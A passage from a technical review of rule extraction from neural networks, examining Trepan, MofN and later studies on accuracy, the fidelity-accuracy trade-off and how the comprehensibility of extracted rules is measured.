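| Stress (NETtalk) | 87.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 89.3 |

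Trepan was more accurate than C4.5 on all six tasks, and significantly so on four (heart disease, protein-coding regions, stress and telephone faults). It was significantly more accurate than ID2-of-3+ on three. On votes, it led ID2-of-3+ by half a percentage point, which amounts to classifying about two more members of Congress correctly.

ID2-of-3+ was 1.4 points more accurate than Trepan on NETtalk, which was also a significant difference. Craven attributed this mostly to the limit of 31 internal nodes on Trepan's trees, since the ID2-of-3+ trees for this task were several times larger. His measurements partly support this, because Trepan's fidelity on NETtalk was still rising as the trees approached the limit. But he did not grow them past it, so we don't know whether a larger Trepan tree would have been more accurate than the ID2-of-3+ trees. For someone willing to accept a large tree,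 learning directly from the data gave better accuracy on this task.

### How firm the early results were

The C4.5 baseline for heart disease was 3.6 points higher in the thesis than in the conference paper, although the networks' scores on the four shared tasks were identical. Craven describes a slightly wider choice of pruning levels as one change. The difference between the two runs of C4.5 was at least a third as large as Trepan's original lead on that task.

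Significance was no steadier. Trepan's lead over C4.5 on votes was 1.6 points both times, yet only the first was significant. On promoters the change went the other way. Craven also tried a version of MofN for ordinary networks, with a form of training that pulls the weights into clusters, and applied Trepan to the same networks. This time Trepan scored 89.1% on promoters and MofN 88.9%, against 83.1% for C4.5's trees and 86.5% for the rules that C4.5 makes from its trees. Both extraction methods were significantly better than both forms of C4.5, which had not been true of Trepan in the main experiment. (On NETtalk, too, both extraction methods beat C4.5, but he left ID2-of-3+ out of this comparison.)

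The test checks whether the differences between two methods are consistent across folds. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, so the ten differences are not independent and the test tends to give significant results somewhat too easily. A result that is significant in one run but not the next should count as weak evidence for a small difference. Heart disease is the only task on which the lead over C4.5 was large in both tables.

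A more basic limitation is how Craven chose the tasks. He states that he selected them because networks already predicted better on them than the direct learners did. That fits the purpose of extraction, but it means the tables show only that when a network beats a tree on a problem, an extracted tree will usually keep some of the advantage. They don't show how common such problems are. Craven cited earlier comparisons only as evidence that some exist, and wrote that no learning method is best for every problem. Results like Towell and Shavlik's on splice junctions might be more common in a set of tasks chosen without regard to the result. Even in Craven's exchange-rate study, which used a network that others had built, none of the differences in accuracy was significant.

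These experiments also include no comparison that changes only the source of the labels. Trepan differs from C4.5 in its use of a network, but also in its tests, its stopping rules and the order in which it grows a tree. ID2-of-3+ is a closer match to Trepan. Trepan's lead in accuracy over ID2-of-3+ was smaller than its lead over C4.5 on three of the six tasks, and on a fourth Trepan was less accurate than ID2-of-3+.

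### Comparisons across many data sets

Later researchers used more data sets, and at first the results favored extraction. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, tested new tree-extraction algorithms on 16 real-world data sets and reported that the extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. Junqué de Fortuny and Martens (2014), in *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction*, used 25 data sets and extracted trees and rules from neural networks and two other opaque models, support vector machines and random forests (large groups of trees whose predictions are combined). Their extracted rules were significantly more accurate than those from traditional rule learners.

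Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, doubted that such comparisons had been strict enough. They reviewed 21 earlier extraction methods and credited only five with improving on the accuracy of a directly learned model. In four of those five cases, the researchers had not restricted the size of the rules. An extracted tree could then win by being larger, or the direct tree could lose because nobody had stopped it from fitting accidents of the training data. (The review is a little hard on Trepan. It records no information about Trepan's effect on accuracy and no tuned baseline, although Craven and Shavlik compared it with C4.5 and chose C4.5's pruning level by cross-validation.)

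In their own experiments, Arzamasov and colleagues trained on only 100 or 400 cases from each of 30 data sets, repeating this with 25 different divisions of the data. They trained an opaque model, used it to label invented cases, and gave these to a tree or rule learner along with the real training cases. For trees, the real and invented cases totaled 100,000. The baseline was the same learner trained on the real cases alone. They tried more than a dozen ways of inventing cases, including some closely related to Trepan's method and to Junqué de Fortuny and Martens's.

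When the trees could grow almost freely, nearly every method of inventing cases improved their accuracy. But when the researchers either limited trees to eight leaves or chose the number of leaves by cross-validation, several methods tended to do worse than the baseline with 400 training cases. These included the feature-by-feature model that Trepan uses and the method based on Junqué de Fortuny and Martens's work, which places new cases near the boundary between classes.

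Four methods still helped consistently. Each makes a new case by moving a small distance from a real one or by picking a point between two neighbouring real cases. The new cases therefore tend to keep the combinations of feature values that occur in the data. The feature-by-feature model doesn't ensure this, which is how Craven's telephone task had failed. With the method that places a bell curve around each whole case, the extracted trees were 20% to 60% closer to the opaque model's accuracy than the direct trees were. In one set of 750 paired runs, with 400 training cases, a random forest as the opaque model and a tuned number of leaves, the extracted tree was more accurate in 479, tied in 64 and less accurate in 207.

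This is the best evidence that extraction can improve on a well-tuned direct learner, but it is also evidence that the improvement is far from guaranteed. The evidence is only indirect for neural networks, because the opaque models were all random forests or boosted trees.

### The same learner with and without a network

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, made the comparison that was missing from the 1990s by training the same evolutionary rule learner either on the correct labels or on a neural network's answers to the same cases. They used three medical data sets, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each one, they trained on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of cases, setting aside patients with extreme values. This gave nine comparisons, each averaged over ten runs.

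On held-out cases from the middle range, the rules learned from the network were more accurate in seven of the nine comparisons. The margins were small, ranging from 2.4 points ahead to 0.7 behind and averaging 0.6 points ahead. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out errors and oddities in the original labels, so the rule learner has less noise to fit.

They then rewarded the rule learner for using fewer conditions as well as for accuracy. The extracted rules were now more accurate in only four of the nine comparisons, mostly because the direct rules had improved. Averaged over the breast cancer and heart disease comparisons, the direct rules rose from 89.9% to about 91.2%, and the extracted rules rose from 90.8% to about the same level. These averages leave out diabetes because the direct learner's three scores there are identical in both experiments, which looks like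 a copying error. Penalizing size also discourages a learner from fitting noise, so if the network helped by smoothing the labels, the penalty seems to have made most of that help unnecessary, much as limiting tree size removed the benefit of many methods in 2021.

In a further experiment they withheld the original data, drew cases at random from the range of each feature, and had the network label them. The extracted rules were less accurate than rules learned directly from real cases in all nine comparisons, by between 0.3 and 6.3 points. Arzamasov and colleagues had obtained almost the same accuracy as before when they trained trees only on invented cases, but they had modelled those cases on real ones. The network's answers are a good substitute for data only in regions where the network had training data.

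*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports a larger advantage for extracted rules, which its system writes as a logic program. Across five network designs, the networks were all over 95% accurate and the rules were 92.6% to 94% accurate, while a decision tree learned directly from the data scored 84.4%. However, this gap comes from one data set and one baseline tree, and the 2021 results suggest that a tuned baseline might have narrowed it.

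### Whether a network is the right source

Early advocates of extraction assumed that networks would often be the most accurate models available. This is now doubtful for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, as in nearly all the examples above. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) cites large studies in which neural networks often failed to beat gradient-boosted trees consistently. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small trees, each grown to correct the errors of those before it.

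This finding weakens the case for extracting rules from a network in particular. Trepan needs only a model it can query, and Arzamasov and colleagues chose forests and boosted trees as their sources partly because they classify well. Extraction can still be worthwhile, because a sum of hundreds of trees is about as hard to read as a network and may beat a small tree by just as much. Someone with a few hundred patient records who wants accurate, readable rules would do better to tune a small tree first, then see whether any opaque model clearly beats it on held-out patients, and extract rules from that model if one does. A more accurate source doesn't help someone who wants to find out what an existing network has learned, because its rules would describe a different model.

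## Can rules have high fidelity and high accuracy at once?

In the 1990s, researchers scored extracted rules on both fidelity and accuracy, whatever the rules were for. Zhou argued in 2004 that this was a mistake because, unless the network is perfect, improving one score eventually requires lowering the other.

### Copy the error or correct it

The question arose from Zhou's own work. In 2003, he and two colleagues published an extraction algorithm that could be configured in two ways. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The researchers did not address which configuration a user should prefer.

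Zhou considers a single test case that the network classifies wrongly. Revising the rules to give the network's answer lowers their accuracy, while revising them to give the correct answer lowers their fidelity. Raising fidelity to 100% therefore gives the rules exactly the network's accuracy, even if they were more accurate before.

Lal and Mithal (2022) designed their NN2Rules algorithm for perfect fidelity. It converts a network into a list of rules that makes the same prediction as the network on every possible input, and therefore has the same accuracy. Any change that made the list more accurate would lower its fidelity.

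With three or more classes, the rules and the network can also give different wrong answers, which lowers both fidelity and accuracy. Zhou leaves this case out.

Zhou's remedy is to decide first what the rules are for. In "rule extraction using neural networks", the aim is an accurate classifier that people can read, and the network is only a tool for making one. Zhou would judge these rules on accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, and drop fidelity. In "rule extraction for neural networks", the aim is to understand how a trained network works, so he would keep fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility, and drop accuracy. He considers it undesirable for these rules to be more accurate than the network, because they then can't show how it works.

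Zhou treats an accurate classifier as the main goal and understanding the network as secondary. He reasons that people choose networks because they are more accurate on some problems, and that where they aren't, people should use something else. This ranking is the weaker part of his case, because an engineer validating a network that a hospital already uses can't choose another technique and only needs to understand the network. But his argument about the single test case doesn't depend on the ranking.

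### How far the scores conflict

That argument establishes that a conflict exists without measuring it. For a task with two classes, the size of the conflict follows from some simple bookkeeping. Whenever the rules and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *c* be the share of all cases where the network is wrong and the rules correct it, and *e* the share where the network is right and the rules make a new error. Then

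disagreement = 1 − fidelity = *c* + *e*

rule accuracy = network accuracy + *c* − *e*

Replacing *e* with disagreement − *c* gives

rule accuracy = network accuracy − disagreement + 2*c*.

Neither *c* nor *e* can be negative, so the disagreement must be at least as large as the difference between the two accuracies. In other words,

fidelity ≤ 1 − |network accuracy − rule accuracy|.

If the rules' accuracy differs from the network's by five percentage points in either direction, their fidelity can be at most 95%. This limit holds for any number of classes, but the identity above holds only for two, because with three or more classes the rules and the network can both misclassify an example and still disagree.

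If the network makes no errors, the rules have none to correct, so *c* is zero, the rules' accuracy equals their fidelity, and the dilemma disappears. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) reports a case close to this, on a data set of tic-tac-toe positions where the network was 98.1% accurate. The extracted trees had a fidelity of 91.2% and an accuracy of 91.3%. On a data set about blood donors, the network was only 74.9% accurate, and the trees had a fidelity of 97.5% but an accuracy of 74.6%.

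Adding the two scores together shows where the conflict begins:

fidelity + rule accuracy = 1 + network accuracy − 2*e*.

When the rules correct one of the network's errors, their accuracy rises and their fidelity falls by the same amount, so the sum of the two scores stays the same. When the rules make an error that the network did not, both scores fall. Rules that make such new errors can therefore improve on both scores by removing them, and the trade-off becomes unavoidable only when none remain.

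The ten cases scored by hand earlier contain one disagreement of each kind. The network and the pair of short rules were both 70% accurate, and the rules had 80% fidelity to the network. The rules made an error on case 6 that the network did not, and they corrected the network's error on case 5. Fixing the rules' answer on case 6 would raise their fidelity to 90% and their accuracy to 80%. Changing their answer on case 5 to match the network as well would raise fidelity to 100% but lower accuracy back to 70%.

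### Trepan's trees and the network's errors

Craven and Shavlik did not report how many of their networks' errors the Trepan trees corrected, but this can be calculated from their published scores using the identity, because all four tasks have two classes. On heart disease, fidelity was 94.1%, so the tree and the network disagreed on 5.9% of cases. The tree was 2.7 points less accurate than the network. It therefore corrected the network's errors on *c* = (5.9 − 2.7) / 2 = 1.6% of cases and made new errors on the other 4.3%. The table gives the same calculation for each task, based on rounded averages. All columns except the last show percentages of all cases.

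| Task | Network's errors | Errors the tree corrected | New errors by the tree | Share of network's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 90% |
| Promoters | 9.4 | 5.65 | 8.65 | 40% |
| Protein-coding regions | 5.9 | 2.45 | 5.15 | 58% |
| Votes in Congress | 7.8 | 1.35 | 2.75 | 83% |

On the heart-disease data, the networks misclassified about 47 of the 303 patients. The trees repeated about 42 of these errors, corrected 5 and added 13. On the promoter data, the networks misclassified about 44 of 468 sequences, and the trees corrected about 26 of these errors and added about 40. Someone reading the trees to find the networks' weaknesses would have had a fair chance of finding them on heart disease but a poor chance on promoters, even though the two fidelity scores differ by less than nine points.

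Differences between experiments matter more than rounding, which affects the two middle columns by less than a tenth of a point. In Craven's thesis, which reports a later version of the same comparison, the share for promoters is 59% instead of 40%, while the other three shares change by less than three points. An extracted tree can also repeat a network's error without having learned it from the network. Some patients are hard to classify by any method, and a tree grown without a network would get some of the same ones wrong.

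On all four tasks the new errors outnumber the corrections, as they must when a tree is less accurate than its network. This has a practical consequence. Suppose someone could remove disagreements at random, with no idea which side was right. Each point of fidelity gained would then change accuracy, on average, by

(network accuracy − rule accuracy) / disagreement,

which is a gain of 0.46 points on heart disease and 0.21 on promoters. So for trees like these, raising fidelity was a sensible way to raise accuracy as well, and Craven and Shavlik's practice of growing the tree wherever it could gain most fidelity did not work against them. The sign changes once the rules are more accurate than the network. From then on, greater fidelity costs accuracy on average.

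The 25 data sets in the 2022 experiments, which also have two classes each, follow the same pattern. On average, the networks were 80.6% accurate and the trees 77.9%, and fidelity was 88.3%. By the same calculation, the trees corrected the networks' errors on 4.5% of cases and made new errors on 7.2%. They repeated about 77% of the networks' errors.

### Rules that beat their network

Zhou lists six papers, published between 1993 and 2003, in which extracted rules classified new cases better than the networks they came from. It is harder to establish how often this happens. In the 2022 experiments, the trees were more accurate than the networks on 6 of the 25 data sets, but by at most 0.8 points, margins that could easily be due to chance.

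Towell and Shavlik offer an explanation in one of the six papers. On splice junctions, the rules from their MofN algorithm made fewer errors on test cases than the networks did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The form of the rules can't explain the advantage, because a network can express any M-of-N rule and many other functions. They concluded that extraction reduces overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training cases. MofN deletes weak links and averages the weights of the rest, which probably removes some of the effects of those accidents.

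They gave three pieces of evidence. First, in an earlier experiment MofN's rules had also been more accurate than the networks on promoters, but this advantage disappeared when they changed the training method to reduce overfitting, because the networks improved and the rules stayed about the same. Second, the rules' accuracy fell less than the networks' from training cases to test cases. Third, other researchers had found that pruning a network's superfluous parts often improves its performance on new cases.

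The first of these is the most convincing, because the effect goes away when the supposed cause is changed. The second is weak on its own. SUBSET's rules were also almost as accurate on test cases as on training cases, but only because they were poor on both.

Towell and Shavlik ran a more controlled test on the MONKS problems, two artificial tasks whose correct rules are known. The cases are 432 imaginary figures, covering every combination of six features such as head shape, jacket colour and whether the figure is smiling. In the first problem, a figure is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, exactly two of six conditions must hold; the six include a round head, a smile and a tie. This second definition takes 15 ordinary if-then rules with six antecedents each, but only one rule in M-of-N form, "two of these six and not three of them".

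They damaged the correct rules on purpose, for instance by deleting conditions, adding irrelevant ones or swapping one for another, and built a network from each damaged set. Each trial then went as follows:

1. Train a copy of the network on a small share of the figures.
2. Extract rules from it with MofN and with SUBSET.
3. Test the network and both rule sets on all 432 figures.
4. If any of the three makes a mistake, start again from a fresh copy with a slightly larger training set.

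The result is the smallest training set from which each of the three classifies every figure correctly. Towell and Shavlik averaged 25 repetitions for each kind of damage.

In all but one of the plotted conditions, MofN's rules reached perfect accuracy with fewer training examples than the network needed. Whenever the rules were perfectly accurate and the network was not, the network still classified all its training examples correctly. Its errors on unseen figures came from the combined effect of many weak links, which MofN had deleted. SUBSET, which does no such pruning, usually needed more examples than either MofN or the network. On one version of the first problem, it never extracted the correct concept, although the network learned it reliably from half the figures.

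Zhou's dilemma is clearest at the stage where MofN's rules are perfect and the network is not. Because the rules are 100% accurate, their fidelity equals the network's accuracy, and they can gain fidelity only by reproducing some of the network's mistakes. The rules are also useless for finding those mistakes, because the extraction removed the weak links that cause them.

The MONKS results show that pruning can make rules more accurate than the network they came from, but the conditions were favourable. The labels contain no errors, and the true definitions are short when written as M-of-N rules, so simplifying a network into that form is likely to bring it closer to those definitions. On a real problem with no short description, the same simplification could remove something the network had learned correctly. The plotted results also leave out seven of the 15 kinds of damage to the second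 problem, in which the networks could not learn even their training examples. MofN rarely recovered the correct rules from those networks.

### No halfway point?

In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley (2020) calls Zhou's critique "devastating" and agrees that there is "no coherent halfway point" between fidelity and accuracy. People who want to replace the opaque model should optimise for accuracy, and those who want to keep it and understand it should optimise for fidelity. Bewley complains that researchers have only partly accepted this and still evaluate their work on an improvised mixture of scores.

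The paper extends the argument to agents, programs that act repeatedly in a changing environment, such as a controller that drives a simulated car. There is usually no list of correct actions for an agent, so the total reward it collects replaces accuracy as the criterion. Fidelity also becomes ambiguous, because it can measure agreement either in the situations the original agent meets or in those its readable copy meets when it is in control. These two measures diverge, as they would have if Craven's tree had run the elevators itself.

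Bewley gives examples of how a mixture of scores can mislead. In his earlier work with colleagues, on decision trees that imitated driving programs, the largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the programs' choices on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Coppens and colleagues trained a tree to imitate an agent playing a Mario game, then scored the tree on reward. As the tree grew, its reward levelled off at about 30% below the agent's, and doubling the tree's size at the last step did not improve it.

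These examples show that close agreement with the original doesn't guarantee good performance, but for a different reason from the one Zhou gave. Zhou's rules lose accuracy by copying the network's mistakes, whereas a driving tree can crash because of the few choices on which it differs from a competent original. In Bewley's driving example, those rare disagreements could be what limits performance, rather than too much fidelity, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell which.

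### Learning from the network without imitating it closely

Ulf Johansson led a series of experiments that pursued the first of Zhou's goals, an accurate and readable classifier. In these experiments, the cases to be classified are already known and only their labels are missing, as when a company decides which existing customers to write to. A strong but opaque model, the oracle, labels these cases, and an ordinary tree or rule learner then trains on the labeled cases.

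Johansson, Löfström and colleagues (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Opaque Models*, found on 17 data sets that rules learned only from the oracle's labels for the test cases were significantly more accurate than rules the same algorithm extracted from the training cases. They were also more accurate than standard decision trees, and more compact. Johansson and Niklasson (2009), in *Evolving decision trees using oracle guides*, used a group of neural networks as the oracle and compared seven ways of combining its labels with the original training data on 26 data sets. Trees that used the training data alone had the lowest test accuracy.

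The most relevant result for Zhou's argument comes from Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2012), who named the method oracle coaching and tested it on 30 data sets. Adding the real training labels to the oracle's labels gave significantly better results than using the oracle's labels alone. Their analysis of fidelity found that the way to improve the readable model was to use a better oracle, rather than to make the model agree more closely with its oracle. This is what one would expect from Zhou's division, because real labels give the learner a chance to avoid some of the oracle's mistakes.

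Johansson, Sonstrod and Lofstrom (2011), in *One Tree to Explain Them All*, had coached single trees with a random forest, also on 30 data sets. The trees were as accurate as the forest on the cases in question without having perfect fidelity, and most were compact. If a tree and its forest are equally accurate but sometimes disagree, *c* must equal *e*, so the tree corrects as many errors as it introduces.

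This evidence is narrower than the number of data sets suggests. Researchers score a coached tree on the same cases it was fitted to, although the tree never uses their correct labels. A standard tree doesn't have that advantage. The results apply to a known batch of cases and don't show how well the same tree would do on new ones.

In another paper from the group, *Rule Extraction with Guaranteed Fidelity* (2014), Johansson, König and colleagues make the user choose between fidelity and accuracy. The user sets an acceptable rate, say 5%, for either disagreements with the opaque model or errors. The method, conformal prediction, stays within that limit by letting the extracted model return more than one possible class when a case is unclear. They tested three versions on 27 data sets, and all three kept the guarantees. They recommend limiting disagreements when explaining an existing model,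 and limiting errors when building a readable one.

### Reasons to want both scores

Zhou and Bewley are right that a researcher who averages fidelity and accuracy into a single target has not decided what the rules are for. But a researcher with only one of the two goals can still have good reasons to want both scores reported.

Someone who wants accurate rules may have few labelled cases but thousands of unlabelled ones. Measuring fidelity needs no labels, and fidelity limits how far the rules' accuracy can be from the network's. If a network is 90% accurate and the rules agree with it on 97% of cases of the same kind, the rules must be between 87% and 93% accurate. A hospital replacing a network with readable rules has another reason to measure fidelity, even if the rules are more accurate overall. Its doctors are used to the network's answers and will want to know how many patients, and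 which ones, would get a different answer from the rules.

Accuracy helps someone who wants to understand a network find its mistakes. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* shows how this could work by estimating fidelity separately for each leaf of an extracted tree. One of the networks in its experiments, with five hidden layers and 91,456 parameters, predicted whether a molecule blocks an enzyme that the human body uses to break down drugs. The network was 76.4% accurate, and the extracted tree was 71.8% accurate. One leaf of the tree predicted no blocking for molecules that dissolve relatively well in water, with an estimated fidelity between 96% and 100%. Another leaf's estimated fidelity was between 45% and 66%, so it gave almost no information about what the network would predict there.

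Johansson and colleagues got these ranges by setting aside a third of the training cases and using the network's predictions for them to adjust the tree's estimates. This brought the average estimate over the 25 data sets to within one point of the true figure. Without this step, estimates based on the training cases were six points too high on average.

They suggest that a labelled set of held-out cases could show whether the network is right, which their trees alone cannot. On a two-class task, if a leaf has a fidelity of 97% but its answer is correct for only 40% of the cases that reach it, the network's own accuracy on those cases must lie between 37% and 43%. The conditions leading to that leaf then give a readable description of a group of cases that the network regularly gets wrong. Zhou's criteria for understanding a network would leave out the accuracy score that reveals this.

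## Does a smaller rule set mean one that is easier to understand?

Researchers can compute fidelity and accuracy, but not comprehensibility, by comparing two lists of answers. In the 1990s they instead counted the parts of a rule set and assumed that fewer parts made it easier to understand. But different ways of counting can rank the same rule sets in opposite orders, and the counts also depend on the notation used to write the rules.

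### What researchers counted

Towell and Shavlik plotted each method by its number of rules and total antecedents. They also charted the average number of antecedents per rule, separating plain ones such as "x1" from negated ones such as "not x5". Craven counted a tree's internal nodes (those that hold a test) and its feature references. A test on a single feature counts as one reference, and an M-of-N test counts as N because it lists N conditions.

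Craven's five-input network can be described exactly by three plain rules with nine antecedents in total, two of them negated. A tree with an M-of-N test needs two internal nodes and four feature references. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs six internal nodes and therefore six references. All three descriptions produce the same output for every possible input.

On real problems, SUBSET produced much larger rule sets, with 322 rules and 1,582 antecedents for promoters and 364 rules and 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. These were too large to fit on Towell and Shavlik's chart. Towell and Shavlik used the biologists' original rules as a standard of readability. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the originals and about as many antecedents, so Towell and Shavlik judged MofN's sets likely to be easy to understand.

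MofN's last step rewrites its rules in a simpler form, which can turn one rule into several and repeat some antecedents. Towell and Shavlik counted the rules before this step, and they acknowledge that their charts "blithely ignore these complications". For LINUS, however, they counted every antecedent behind each of the biologists' conclusions that its rules used. If they had counted each conclusion as one antecedent, LINUS's rule sets would have been about as small as C4.5's.

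### The psychology behind the counts

Craven justified his counts on the premise that, within a given notation and "other things being equal", simpler descriptions are better. He also cited psychological research, including Neisser and Weene's 1962 experiments, to support the idea that people prefer simple concepts. Towell and Shavlik cited the same experiments as evidence that negated antecedents make rules harder to evaluate. They also cited a 1956 book by Bruner and colleagues for the claim that rules with many antecedents are hard to understand, and a paper by George Miller from the same year for the limits of human comprehension.

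Miller's paper reviewed experiments on two abilities. One was identifying a single stimulus, such as a tone, from a known set. With tones, people began to make mistakes once the set had more than about six. The other was repeating a list just heard, and people could usually manage about seven items. Neither task involves a printed rule, which a reader can look at again. Towell and Shavlik nevertheless relied on Miller when they described the average rule from both SUBSET and MofN as "well within the limits of human comprehensibility". SUBSET's promoter rules averaged 4.9 antecedents each, but a reader would have had to read 322 of them.

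Miller also stressed that an item is whatever a person treats as a single unit, or chunk. People who have learned to regroup a string of ones and zeros into larger numbers can remember many more digits. The number of chunks in a rule therefore depends on what the reader knows and cannot be found by counting antecedents.

Bruner and colleagues, and Neisser and Weene, studied how people discover concepts from examples. Bruner and colleagues showed participants cards that varied in features such as shape and color, and told them whether each card was an example of the concept. The participants had to work out which combination of features the experimenter had in mind. Someone reading an extracted rule is given the rule and has to understand or apply it, which may be difficult for different reasons.

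Even so, Neisser and Weene's results give the antecedent count some support. They arranged concepts with at most two relevant attributes in three levels, and people found the higher levels harder. The lowest level has "A is present" and "A is absent", the middle level includes "A and B" and "A or B", and the highest has "A or B but not both" and "both or neither". Written as plain rules, concepts at these levels need one, two and four antecedents respectively, so the total number of antecedents rises with difficulty. The number of attributes doesn't distinguish the middle level from the highest, because it is two at both. Negating a single attribute doesn't change the level.

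Other things were nearly equal in these experiments, because the concepts were tiny and the participants' knowledge of the world was of little use. They don't show whether the same relationship holds for a doctor reading a tree with 20 medical tests.

### One function in several notations

An M-of-N rule can replace a large number of plain rules. If its conditions are independent of one another, writing it out takes one plain rule for each way of choosing M conditions from N:

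number of plain rules = N! / (M! (N − M)!)

Written as plain rules, a 2-of-3 rule becomes three rules, but a 3-of-7 rule becomes 35, with 105 antecedents in all. In a shortened set of SUBSET's promoter rules, Towell and Shavlik found three rules that amounted to a 2-of-3 rule and another group that approximated a 3-of-7 rule. SUBSET's rule sets were enormous in large part because its notation could not express "at least three of these".

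MofN's own rules can take a third form, in which the conditions have weights. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, A is true if

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

The simplification step turns this into three rules: "two of {B, C, D, E}", "one of {B, C, D, E} and two of {X, Y, Z}", and "X and Y and Z". The table shows how the function's size changes with the notation.

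| Notation | Rules | Antecedents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rule | 1 | 7 |
| M-of-N and plain rules | 3 | 14 |
| Plain rules only | 19 | 51 |

The charts used the weighted version, which is the smallest by both counts. But it requires the reader to multiply, add and compare the result with a threshold, and neither count includes these steps. MofN keeps a rule in weighted form whenever simplifying it would take more than five rules.

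One of the trees that Craven printed as typical of Trepan's output recognises protein-coding DNA from the presence or absence of three-letter "words" in a sequence. It has only two internal nodes, an 11-of-13 test and a 14-of-28 test, but they contain 41 feature references, 25 of them negated. Writing out the 14-of-28 test alone would take 40,116,600 plain rules. M-of-N notation is clearly the better choice here, but probably few readers could look at the 28 conditions and say what kind of sequence satisfies 14 of them.

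### Counts that disagree

Craven's two measures are identical for C4.5, because its trees test one feature at each node, but they can differ widely for Trepan. The table gives the average sizes from his thesis.

| Task | C4.5 nodes and references | Trepan nodes | Trepan references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding regions | 153.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 15.5 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Stress (NETtalk) | 87.8 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
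| Promoters | 7.0 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 35.0 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Votes in Congress | 11.2 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

On heart disease, Trepan's trees have fewer nodes than C4.5's but more references. On the other tasks, the tree with fewer nodes also has fewer references, but the difference in size depends on which is counted. Trepan's promoter trees have less than twice as many nodes as C4.5's but 15 times as many references. On protein-coding regions, C4.5's trees are 17 times larger by nodes but only about twice as large by references.

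ID2-of-3+, the direct learner with M-of-N tests, shows the same conflict. Its protein-coding trees averaged 63.3 nodes, fewer than half as many as C4.5's, but they had 344.3 references, more than twice as many. Craven also tried ID2-of-3+ without the statistical check that stops it from adding conditions to a test for little benefit. On NETtalk this cut the average tree from 137 nodes to 66 but increased its references from 258 to about 630. Counting only nodes would have made the change look like a large improvement in comprehensibility.

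Craven wrote that broad trends were hard to see in these sizes, but argued that Trepan's trees were generally as comprehensible as those learned directly from the data. The figures support this for four or five of the tasks, depending on how much weight references are given. They don't support it for promoters, where C4.5's trees were smaller by both counts. A reader might still prefer Trepan's promoter trees because they were more accurate.

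Counting rules adds another conflict, which appears in Craven's comparison of Trepan with C4.5's rules and MofN for ordinary networks. To put all three in the same form, he converted each Trepan tree into rules, one per path to a leaf. For the promoter task, he kept only the rules that predict "promoter" and classified everything else as a non-promoter. The last column is calculated from his averages.

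| Method | Rules | Antecedents | Antecedents per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 23.2 | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| MofN for ordinary networks | 8.2 | 119.6 | 14.6 |
| Trepan, as rules | 6.7 | 217.7 | 32.5 |

Trepan produced the fewest rules but the most antecedents, while C4.5 produced the most rules but the fewest antecedents. Craven called the three methods roughly comparable on this task, a judgment that depends on how the two counts are weighed. He also pointed out that turning a tree into rules exaggerates its size, because every rule repeats the tests near the root. On NETtalk, Trepan's trees had 71.7 feature references, which rose to 337.0 when the trees were rewritten as rules.

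Limiting the number of antecedents in each rule can increase the number of rules. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule and, according to Towell and Shavlik, still extracted over 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs.

### Size and fidelity

A description can always be made shorter by leaving something out, so its size means little unless its fidelity is also known. Trepan lets the user limit the number of internal nodes in a tree. It adds one node at a time, so each run produces a series of trees, each extending the one before. Trepan sets aside a tenth of the training data and returns the tree with the highest fidelity on that data.

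Craven plotted fidelity against the number of nodes for all six tasks. The trade-off between size and fidelity was clearest on NETtalk, where fidelity was still rising near the limit of 31 nodes. A tree of five or ten nodes would have described that network noticeably less well. On promoters and telephone faults, larger trees hardly improved fidelity, so there was little reason to let them grow.

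The form of the tests also affects the trade-off between size and fidelity. On the promoters data set, a tree with a single M-of-N test had higher fidelity than much larger trees with single-feature tests. But Craven noted that the number of nodes doesn't reflect how complex the tests inside them are.

Comparing the thesis with the earlier paper by Craven and Shavlik shows why that matters. The thesis roughly doubled the limit on nodes. On protein-coding regions, fidelity rose from 92.4% in the paper to 94.1% in the thesis, while the average number of nodes fell from 10.0 to 9.0. Judged by nodes, the new trees were better on both criteria, but their feature references nearly doubled, from 36.0 to 70.5. On promoters, fidelity rose by 3.4 points, nodes rose from 9.2 to 11.7, and references more than quadrupled, from 23.8 to 105.5. Other settings also changed. In particular, Trepan chose each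 test using at least ten times as many cases, which may have let it detect the small effects of many more features.

The size of an extracted rule set depends partly on the network. Craven observed that the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence, so any faithful tree would have to be fairly large. If a network is complicated, a long description may therefore be accurate and a short one may have left out most of the network.

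Trepan's way of choosing the final tree gives no weight to size below the limit. An extra node that raises fidelity by a tenth of a point is enough to make it return a larger tree. Craven proposed a better definition of success, borrowed from a branch of learning theory called agnostic learning. The user first decides which descriptions are short enough to read, say all trees with at most five nodes. Call this set *H*, and let error(*h*) be one minus the fidelity of a tree *h*. An extraction method succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a tree *h* for which

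error(*h*) − (smallest error of any tree in *H*) ≤ ε.

The definition requires the method to almost always find a tree nearly as faithful as the best tree of the permitted size. It doesn't require high fidelity, which may be impossible for a short tree, and it separates the method's failings from the limits of the notation.

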